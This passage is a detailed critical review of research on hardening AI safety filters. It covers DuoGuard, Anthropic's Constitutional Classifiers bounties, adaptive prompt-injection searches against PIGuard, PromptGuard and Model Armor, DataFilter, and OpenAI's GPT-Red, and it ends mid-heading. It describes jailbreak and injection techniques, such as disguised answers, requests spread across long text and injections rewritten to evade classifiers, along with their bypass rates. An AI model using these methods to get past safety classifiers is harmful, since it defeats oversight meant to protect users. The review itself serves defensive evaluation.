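The Commonwealth Bank's training loop improves the attacker model, but generated text can also train the filter. DuoGuard trains a filter and a text generator against each other. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic had language models write training examples from a list of allowed and forbidden content, then paid people to attack the trained classifiers.

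### DuoGuard's filter and generator

For *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about two million labelled texts in English, French, German and Spanish, 81% of them in English. A filter trained on this collection did worse in the other three languages. They built DuoGuard to fill the gap with generated text, particularly text the filter got wrong.

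DuoGuard's filter is a classifier built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. It checks both users' messages and models' answers for harmful content. The generator is an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It takes a text from the collection and writes eight new versions in a chosen language, with instructions to keep the original label of harmful or harmless.

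The filter then assigns a probability p to the correct label for each version. Training tries to reduce the filter's loss, −log p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. The generator's reward for a text equals the filter's loss on it.

DuoGuard's generator can also earn this reward by writing a harmless text that the filter wrongly blocks, so it searches for both kinds of error from the start. The attacker models in Cor E's and mistaike's loops search only for attacks that get past the filter, and over-blocking comes up later, if at all.

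Deng and colleagues train the generator with direct preference optimization. For each pair of texts, this method makes the model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the other, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point.

### Selecting examples without spoiling the labels

Only texts that the filter got wrong join its training data. This saves effort but concentrates labeling mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the generator rewrites 1,000 harmful texts and accidentally makes 20 of them harmless, and the filter is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. The filter misses 49 of the 980 texts that are still harmful. It also correctly passes 19 of the 20 harmless texts, but the loop counts these as errors because they are still labeled "harmful". Of the 68 texts selected for training, 28% have the wrong label, although the generator made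 only 2% of its rewrites harmless.

Deng and colleagues reduce this problem by having the generator's model, as it was before the extra training, rate each text for harm from 1 to 5. They keep a rewrite of a harmless text only if its rating is 2 or lower, and a rewrite of a harmful one only if its rating is at least 3. They also drop refusals and any rewrite whose length differs from the original's by more than 200 characters. If the rating step removed four in five of the spoiled texts in the example and no good ones, the share of wrong labels would fall to about 7%.

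The same rating helps to decide which texts the generator should imitate:

| Filter's verdict | Harm rating | Use in training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | fits the label | preferred |
| right | fits the label | rejected |
| wrong | doesn't fit | rejected, if there is no text of the kind above |
| right | doesn't fit | unsure |

A text that gets past the filter because it is no longer harmful is a false win, like those at the bank. The table shows that the generator gets no credit for such a text, but training discourages it only when the loop has no better candidate for rejection. The generator also started as the same model that does the rating, so the two may misjudge the same texts.

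After each round, Deng and colleagues add the selected texts to the collection and retrain the filter from scratch.

### What the equilibrium result assumes

Deng and colleagues also prove a theorem about this contest. They write the aims of the two players as one expression, which the filter tries to make small and the generator tries to make large:

E[−log p] − β × D

E[−log p] is the filter's average loss on the generator's texts. D measures how far the generator has moved from its starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The theorem shows that the contest has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If β is large enough, the players also get steadily closer to this equilibrium when each repeatedly plays its best reply to the other.

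The proof assumes a finite set of possible texts, each of which the generator writes with probability at least α. It also assumes that the filter always gives each label a probability of at least γ, and that each player finds its exact best reply every round. Training a neural network finds only an approximate best reply.

The condition on β is much more restrictive than it sounds. Even with the most favourable values for its other constants, the proof requires

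β > 4 / (α × γ)

If there are a million possible texts, α can be at most one in a million, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. With γ at 0.01, β must then be above 400 million, and the generator's best reply hardly differs from its starting model. Its probability of writing a text that the filter gets badly wrong, relative to one that the filter gets right, rises by only about a millionth of a percent. A million texts is also very few, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences.

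So the theorem guarantees convergence only for a generator that learns almost nothing. Actual training may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the proof doesn't establish that.

At equilibrium, the filter performs as well as it can on average against this generator's texts. Deng and colleagues overstate this when they interpret the equilibrium as the filter detecting all possible harmful inputs as well as it can. The filter may still make errors at equilibrium, and the theorem places no limit on how often a different attacker would succeed.

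### DuoGuard's scores against larger filters

Deng and colleagues compared DuoGuard with Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma on six public test sets. These are some of the F1 scores in English, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test set | DuoGuard, 0.5B | LlamaGuard 3, 1B | LlamaGuard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 43.4 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 36.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 22.3 | 54.0 |
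| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 45.2 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard scores 11.5 points higher on average than a filter 16 times its size. Its lead in German is similar, at 71.9 to 61.3. Deng and colleagues' timings also make it about 3.6 times as fast as the larger filter, though they report speed-ups from 2.5 to 4.5 times elsewhere in the paper.

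But the comparison favours DuoGuard on at least two of the six sets. Its labelled texts included the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed texts that also appeared in the tests, but the rest still shared a source and a labelling policy with the test texts. Fomin's experiments with held-out datasets showed how much this can help. Leaving ToxicChat and BeaverTails out of the comparison shrinks DuoGuard's lead to 9.2 points.

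DuoGuard's remaining lead depends on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic language. DuoGuard's training data already included several collections of hate speech and toxic comments. If RTP-LX is left out as well, the larger LlamaGuard leads by 69.3 to 67.2. It also leads on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, even though DuoGuard's training included a search for false alarms.

Deng and colleagues report large gains in French, German and Spanish, where the filter needed to improve, after the first round, in which only 13% of the new text was English. The new examples were more numerous as well as harder, so part of the gain could come from having more text in those languages. Training another filter on the same amount of generated text, without selecting examples the filter had misclassified, would separate the two causes.

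The training data also worked for models other than the filter that the examples had fooled. When Deng and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.2 1B, on which Meta built the smaller LlamaGuard 3, the average English score was 75.7. However, all six test sets are fixed, so the scores don't show how well DuoGuard would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

### From a written list to training data

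Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), have the narrower purpose of stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They consider such a method much more dangerous than a trick that works once, because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

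The "constitution" lists harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful kinds include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless kinds include explaining school chemistry and describing common medicines.

To turn the list into training data, Sharma and colleagues use a model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes questions for every category on the list, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. A set of programs and models then produces variations by translating the texts, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The variations keep the meaning of the original, so they can also keep its label.

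Automated red teaming supplies more examples. The same helpful model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and some of the forbidden questions, and uses them to write new attacks, some of which are very long or take several turns. DuoGuard's generator, by contrast, learns from the filter's errors.

Sharma and colleagues found that training on poor attacks could make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a model that doesn't refuse. An attack that fails this check has probably lost its harmful request, and labelling it "harmful" would teach the classifier to block harmless text. DuoGuard's harm rating serves the same purpose, but it is based only on the attack's text, not on how a model would respond.

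The harmless list is mainly meant to limit over-blocking, but Sharma and colleagues also report that leaving it out made the classifiers less robust. The reason may be that a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking the chemistry questions, which lets more harmful questions through.

"Constitutional Classifiers" trains one classifier for the input and another for the output. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop an answer before it is complete.

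### Block rates and costs in 2025

The best-known figures come from an improved version of the classifiers that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks using techniques left out of the training variations. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The rate rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

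There are two reasons to treat the 95% with caution. The attacks were far from independent, because they all targeted the same ten questions and a program built them by combining a set of techniques. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection. If that collection included the attacks used for the final score, the 95% is somewhat too high.

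### What the human red team found

Sharma and colleagues tested an earlier prototype against human attackers. They ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, through the company HackerOne. About 183 of the 405 people they invited took an active part. The testing lasted two months, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work.

To win up to $15,000, participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. A language model compared each answer with those of an unguarded model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high for detail. After their first submission, participants usually learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more.

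None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had signalled a stop.

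Sharma and colleagues estimate that the effort took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs and the hours participants reported, and warn that it could be too high.

Many of the partial successes were also weaker than they looked. Participants reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues later ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against several versions of the model:

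| Version | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| With the input classifier | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the participants had changed their questions so much. If any of the other prompts had got past the input classifier, they would have counted as escapes but not as confirmed bypasses.

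The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, a rate that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractically high. This strictness alone would have stopped many attacks. The later version, which the participants never attacked, increased refusals by only 0.38 points. Readers can still easily combine "no universal jailbreak" with "0.38%" and credit both to one system.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the prototype would hinder someone who needed help with a long technical process. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% with half the detail, and that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the others. For a process with 50 steps, they estimate that the chance of finishing is about 100,000 times lower than with an unguarded model. For five steps, the chance is only about three times lower under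 the same assumptions. They note that the 100,000-fold estimate depends on treating the steps as independent and not allowing the attacker to recover from a mistake.

### The later version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks found on the previous design. Some spread a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking text. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it without the prompt. These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. In two examples, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other.

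To stop such attacks, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute needed by having a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the lightweight classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces this activity anyway.

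Human red teams attacked each design with eight questions. The table counts attacks that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Attacks found | Queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
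| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The result in the first row differs from the 2025 findings. Once Anthropic had a version that refused fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests, people did find universal jailbreaks. Four attacks got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, and the finders estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours each. The questions differed from those in the first bounty, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the usual trade-off between missed attacks and over-blocking.

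The exchange classifier fell to one such attack, which took 100 hours. Nobody found one for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust, but a single attack in 198,000 queries is weak evidence. If this version were no better than the separate classifiers, the red teams would be expected to find 3.7 attacks in that many queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. But the red teams' questions and payments also changed between tests, which may explain some of the difference.

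The savings in computing are much clearer than the fall in over-blocking, which is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own test of the older design gave 0.073%, which is the fairer starting point.

By this stage, the system is no longer strictly an input filter, because its probe works inside the protected model and the system can judge an exchange after the answer has begun. Developers who can only place a filter in front of someone else's model couldn't copy this system.

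### What hours of human testing can establish

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours of human red teaming against Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody fully succeeded in the first bounty, so UK AISI must be counting other tests or using a different standard. In 2026, it reported an automated attack that succeeded against this system.

One success in 3,700 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one in about 660 hours (at 95% confidence). This range accounts only for chance variation among similar attackers. More testing by the same group would not establish a limit on what attackers with other tools could do, and an automated attack can make far more attempts than a person would.

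Cunningham and colleagues had already seen a smaller example of this. In the bounty for their two-stage design, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

Hours are also a poor measure of effort, because participants in two tests with the same number of hours could try very different numbers of attacks. In the test of the final version, participants made about 114 attempts per hour, so many of them were probably using scripts. Some participants in the first bounty had used language models to develop their attacks. "Human red teaming" in these studies therefore includes some automation.

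Payments also affect the result. The first bounty paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, which gave participants little reason to improve an attack beyond that level. Once someone has found and shared a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. The time the best-equipped attacker needs for a first success therefore matters more to a filter's owner than the total hours for all participants. Any report of a long test should also give the number of attempts, the tools, the feedback and the time to each success.

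### Whether the training carries over to new attacks

The 95% block rate is fairly good evidence that training on generated attacks helps with unfamiliar techniques, because the test excluded the techniques used to vary the training data. Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when their training data was varied in more ways.

However, a new technique is not necessarily harder to detect. The output classifier did better on the left-out techniques than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these attacks often damaged the model's answers, making them look more suspicious.

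In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained language models to refuse attacks that had worked, but the refusals didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

The disguised answers are a harder case because Sharma and colleagues had specifically trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a coded conversation. Cunningham and colleagues still found prompts of this kind that worked. More examples might have closed some of these gaps, but Cunningham and colleagues instead let their standard input classifier read the answer as well as the prompt, with no special training for the new task. Some errors occur because a filter lacks information it needs, and no amount of generated training text will fix those.

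Generated attacks may also share the wording habits of the model that wrote them. All of DuoGuard's generated text came from versions of one model, so its filter could have learned to recognise that model's style along with the harm. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) describes a loop that would make this easier to check. The loop repeatedly develops attacks that are hard to detect and uses them to improve the detector. It works with any method of generating text, and a tester can run it with and without fuzzing (making automatic changes to a text).

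With such a loop, a tester could train a filter on attacks from one generator and test it on attacks from another, much as Fomin did with whole datasets. If the filter catches far fewer of the second generator's attacks, and those attacks are no better disguised, it has probably learned the first generator's style.

Harmless text needs the same check, since Shire and Kim's extra training fixed over-blocking only on prompts like the training examples. DuoGuard's generated harmless texts and Anthropic's harmless list could have the same weakness, because they contain only what a model generated or a developer chose to include.

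An average over all traffic can hide over-blocking. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of messages are harmless questions about chemistry and that a hardened filter blocks a fifth of them. That adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which would look like a success. The filter's owner would see the problem only by measuring over-blocking separately for the subjects closest to the forbidden ones.

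## Four filters attacked by a language model and by people

Anthropic's bounties tested its classifiers against people, but no automated attacker had the same goals for comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, first published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested some defences against both people and automated attackers. They attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of them had found that almost no attacks succeeded. Four of the 12 were filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

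The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service, and several of the researchers who attacked it work at Google or Google DeepMind.

### The agent behind the filters

The filters protected an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software such as email, calendars and Slack. Each test combines a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a stranger. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, because the attacker controls only one piece of text that the agent reads while it works, such as a calendar entry. AgentDojo's code then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The injected text must pass the filter and get the agent to carry out the goal, so every success is a confirmed bypass.

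Nasr and colleagues used 80 of these combinations and left out the banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. For Protect AI, they also dropped some goals that the attacker couldn't reach. The attacker was meant to steal a secret, but the filter misclassified the secret as an attack and removed it. Protect AI's results therefore come from a smaller set that is easier for the attacker.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main tests. Nasr and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of that Llama model further trained to resist injections.

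### How the search used feedback

The attacker model was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote eight payloads at a time by changing earlier ones. For each payload, it had access to the filter's verdict, the filter's confidence score and the agent's response. A second model, the critic, rated each attempt from 1 to 10. A program stored the results and selected which old payloads to show the attacker next. Like Rainbow Teaming, the program kept the best payloads in a grid, here arranged by length and variety.

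The critic's rating, like the bank's partial credit for passing an input filter, distinguished near misses from hopeless attempts.

The search could make up to 800 queries for each combination of user request and attacker's goal. The attack success rate below is the share of combinations for which the search found at least one working payload. The "fixed attack" is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary requests that the agent completed when not under attack. All figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

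| Filter | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

Nasr and colleagues write that the attack success rate was above 90% for every filter except PIGuard, but their table gives exactly 90% for Protect AI and Model Armor. PIGuard did best with all four agent models. The search's lowest success rate against it was 49%, with GPT-5 Mini.

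PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search beat it in about 57 of the 80 cases, a weakness that testing with only the fixed attack would have missed. The gap between these two results is much larger than the gaps between old and new fixed sets of attacks, such as the one Young measured for Qwen3Guard-8B, because the search kept revising payloads that failed.

The filters slowed the search. Without a filter, half of its successes came within 13 queries, compared with 46 for PIGuard. These medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the delay. But a program can easily make 46 queries. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well before the limit.

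### What PIGuard's resistance cost

PIGuard also made the agent much less useful. With no attack present, the agent completed 72 of 97 ordinary requests without a filter and 38 with PIGuard. It completed just as few with Protect AI, yet the search still succeeded 90% of the time against that filter, so over-blocking alone doesn't explain why PIGuard did better. However, an owner who wanted a usable agent would probably have to raise PIGuard's threshold, and nobody knows how much of its resistance to attacks would remain.

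PromptGuard didn't substantially reduce the agent's usefulness in Nasr and colleagues' results, although they write that all the filters did. With PromptGuard in place, Gemini completed only two fewer requests, and GPT-5 Mini completed slightly more than it did without a filter. PromptGuard also gave almost no protection. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases both with and without it.

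Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much. Many of the successful payloads read like routine office messages and contained no open instruction to abandon the user's request. A filter that blocked such text would also block many genuine messages, because the difference often lies in whether the instruction relates to what the user asked for, which a filter can't determine from the text alone.

Nasr and colleagues add that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. Their results table covers each filter only on its own, so it doesn't show how much a combination would slow an attacker down.

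### The human competition

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The top scorer won $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful payload, and competitors could take it from one another by finding a shorter one. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted any one scenario.

Competitors typed a payload into a box and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They then learned whether the attack had succeeded and could try again. Nobody told them that a defence might be in place. Human judges reviewed a result if a competitor appealed. This would catch successes that the automatic check had missed, but few attacks that it had wrongly counted as successes, because competitors had no reason to appeal those.

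The study's overview lists human attacks on all four filters. But the account of the competition mentions only five defences, and PromptGuard and Protect AI are the only two of the four filters among the results it gives. For each of them, competitors faced a single combination of user request and attacker's goal, with six versions of the agent. These are some of the shares of submissions that succeeded:

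| Filter | Agent's model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

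The share of successful submissions does not measure how well a filter works. In nine of the 12 comparisons, that share was higher with the filter than without it, but this is more likely due to the scoring than to the filters helping attackers. A successful payload earned 5,000 points minus its token count, so a competitor who had found one working attack had good reason to submit many shorter versions, and each version that worked counted as another success. The two challenges may also have attracted people with different levels of skill.

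The best-known number from the competition has the same problem. Nasr and colleagues collected 123 successful injections against filters "even under the strictest setting". They don't give the number of attempts or competitors alongside this figure, or say how many of the 123 were shortened copies of one another. People could get past a filter many times, but without a success rate, their results can't be compared with the search's 71% to 94%.

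Nasr and colleagues also write that competitors beat every challenge, yet the table shows 0.0% for GPT-5 behind Protect AI. Both can be true only if the rate was above zero but rounded down to 0.0%, meaning that fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded.

### People and the search on the same scenarios

The best comparison uses 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Nasr and colleagues conclude that human red teaming works better for now.

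This compares one run of the search with the combined attempts of many people. If each person had only a 1% chance of beating a given scenario and 300 people tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The search wasn't restarted after a bad run, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done significantly better, because results varied a lot from run to run.

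Individual competitors had success rates much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. That lead is too small to show that the best competitor was better than the search. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, whereas the search had the same budget each time.

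Nasr and colleagues also consider people more efficient with queries, since the best participant needed as few as 50, while the search used up to 800 to reach 69%. But they count a scenario as beaten if any competitor succeeds within a given number of queries. If that number applies to each competitor separately, a fair comparison of efficiency would count everyone's queries, which could total 15,000 for 300 people with 50 each.

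Cost is even harder to compare. The prizes come to $500 per challenge, which doesn't count the time of people who won nothing. The comparison doesn't include the cost of the search, but a run needs at most 800 trials of the agent, plus the calls to the attacker model and the critic. The filter's owner can also repeat the search overnight whenever the filter changes, which would be impractical with a competition.

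### Which gaps only one side found

People beat all 29 scenarios and the search beat 20, so only people found a working attack in the other nine. These nine may not be gaps in a filter, because the 29 scenarios cover every kind of defence that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, including ones that only change the prompt, and there is no separate result for filters. Even with a filter in place, the search may have failed because the model behind the filter refused. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search in a quarter of cases with no filter.

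Even when the search and the human competitors both beat a scenario, one side may have used a technique that the other missed. The comparison doesn't sort the successful payloads by technique. Nasr and colleagues say that the search tried many encodings, languages, formats and disguises, and that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. But that compares the search with everything published, and a human tester who knows only part of the literature could still have missed some of the search's attacks.

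The success rates can't show which gaps either side missed. Researchers with both sets of payloads could find out by repairing one copy of a filter to block the search's successful payloads, then counting how many of the competitors' payloads still got through. They could then repair a second copy using the competitors' payloads and test it on the search's. If each repair stopped only the payloads it was based on, the competitors and the search would have found different gaps.

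### Attackers who can't see the confidence score

These results may not apply to real attackers, who seldom see a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the search with the score hidden, so it is unknown how much of the search's success depended on it.

The objection is weak for PromptGuard, Protect AI and PIGuard, because anyone can download these classifiers and read their scores on their own computer. An attacker would have to guess which filter the target uses, but could then develop a payload in private and send only the finished version. This doesn't apply to Model Armor, because Google doesn't release the model.

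*Confidently Wrong* tested this kind of attack on released versions of Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard. A simple program, using only queries to the filters, rewrote real injections as innocent-looking prose. The share of attacks the filters missed rose to nearly 100%.

The rewriting also weakened the attacks. The original injections achieved their goal 38.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the rewrites chosen to evade Protect AI and 15.4% for those chosen to evade PromptGuard. The search by Nasr and colleagues avoided much of this problem because its feedback included the agent's response, so a payload that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent got a poor rating.

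The human competition provides some evidence about attackers who can't see a filter's confidence scores. Some competitors got past PromptGuard and Protect AI without even knowing there was a filter. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which an outside attacker usually can't do without a copy of the agent.

Nasr and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew about one defence, MELON, which isn't a conventional filter. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker wasn't told about the defence and in 95% when it had the paper and the code. Having a trained classifier's weights might help an attacker model less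 than this, because MELON follows a particular procedure that an attacker can plan around.

The scores help the attacker model find weaknesses sooner, so they are useful to an owner testing a filter even if outsiders never see them. The success rate still needs to be reported with a description of what the attacker could see, because a rate measured with full feedback doesn't predict how often an outsider would succeed.

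### DataFilter: developers who reported that their filter broke

DataFilter, also from October 2025, tries to solve the problem of filters judging a text without knowing what the user asked for. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reads the user's request together with the incoming text, removes any instructions that don't belong and passes on the rest. An injection therefore gets through if DataFilter fails to remove it.

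DataFilter's developers first tried it without the user's request. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. They then included the request and tested the filter on four fixed attack templates. GPT-4o obeyed up to 42.5% of injections without a defence and at most 1.2% with DataFilter. It still completed 79.4% of ordinary requests, down from 81.4%.

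DataFilter still missed injected instructions and deleted harmless text. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the filter left in an injected instruction to transfer money because the transfer fitted the request. In another test, which had no attack, it deleted cooking steps from a recipe.

DataFilter's developers then reported that the adaptive search broke their filter. They thank Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search for Nasr and colleagues, for supplying the results, so the attack came from someone who had already used it on other defences and had no stake in DataFilter's success.

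DataFilter's developers also wrote their own attacks, which address the filter directly and try to mislead it about which part of the text is clean. They used six templates for one benchmark and one for AgentDojo. This kind of test is limited because developers decide how hard to attack their own work and may still have the blind spots that produced its weaknesses. A few handwritten templates can reveal a flaw, but a search might still succeed if they all fail. The developers had a reason to report good results, so their statement that the search broke the filter is more convincing than a claim that it had held would have been.

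They soften the admission by saying that the same attack breaches all existing defences, which is an overstatement. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would inevitably fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Those defences work only for some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Even the filters that the search can break differ in strength, and PIGuard resisted the attack more often than PromptGuard.

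## GPT-Red: a trained attacker compared with human red teams

Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search that used an ordinary Gemini model, which had good feedback but no special training. OpenAI has since trained a model to write prompt injections by having it practise on other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model finds more successful attacks than human red teams do.

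GPT-Red attacks a language model with no separate filter in front of it. An attack succeeds when the model does what the attacker wanted, and the results don't show how many of the payloads an input filter would have caught. The work is direct evidence on whether a model can attack better than people, but only indirect evidence about filters.

### Attacker and defenders learn together

Wallace and colleagues use self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks (the "defenders") all learn during the same training run. For indirect prompt injections, each round works like this:

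1. The training program picks a defender and a task, such as searching the web. It also picks a piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak a key.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by being too long or in the wrong format. An invalid attack earns nothing.
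5. The defender comes across a valid attack in the middle of its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Both models train on the results.

Because the defender also has to finish the task, it can't do well by refusing everything. This discourages the equivalent of over-blocking.

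The checks in step 4 resemble the bank's rule that an attack earns nothing if the personal data is missing, but they didn't stop every false win. In one direct injection, the developer's instructions forbid Unicode symbols. The attacker merely asks for an answer in Chinese, which the grading program treats as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities, and they made a separate test category for these attacks. So some of the failures they report for direct injections are probably grading mistakes.

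They also measured how much the trial runs help. They gave an attacker with no special training the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could read each result before writing the next attack. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, especially when it had more queries. Because the number of attempts was equal, the advantage must have come from the feedback. Deep and colleagues' test of a chatbot's defences lacked this comparison.

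### Why a single defender was not enough

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks. Perez and colleagues saw the same thing in 2022, when most of their attacker's questions came to contain the word "invisible". OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a related problem with older automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or wrote new attacks that didn't work.

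To reduce repetition, Beutel and colleagues rewarded variety, while Wallace and colleagues added more defenders, including ones that resist different kinds of attack. If no single style works on all of them, the attacker has to find out what each one is vulnerable to. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. Wallace and colleagues don't report how often the attacker collapsed into one style with a single defender, or how much more varied its attacks became with several.

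Training an attacker against a single filter carries the same risk. The filter's owner could collect hundreds of escapes that all use the same gap, and the count would make the filter look much worse than it is. After the owner closes that gap, the attacker may find nothing more because it has lost the ability to try anything else, and the filter will then look better than it is.

DuoGuard is the closest case because it trains one generator against one filter. Its generator starts with some variety because it rewrites texts from a large collection. The bank's loop drops near-duplicates, but an attacker can still use the same trick in new words.

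An owner could train the attacker against several filters, such as downloadable ones and older versions of their own, before using it to test the current version. The owner should also group escapes by technique before counting them.

It may also help to keep retraining the filter during the run. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on and was more likely to collapse. In controlled tests on direct injections, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

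### What the 84% and 13% measure

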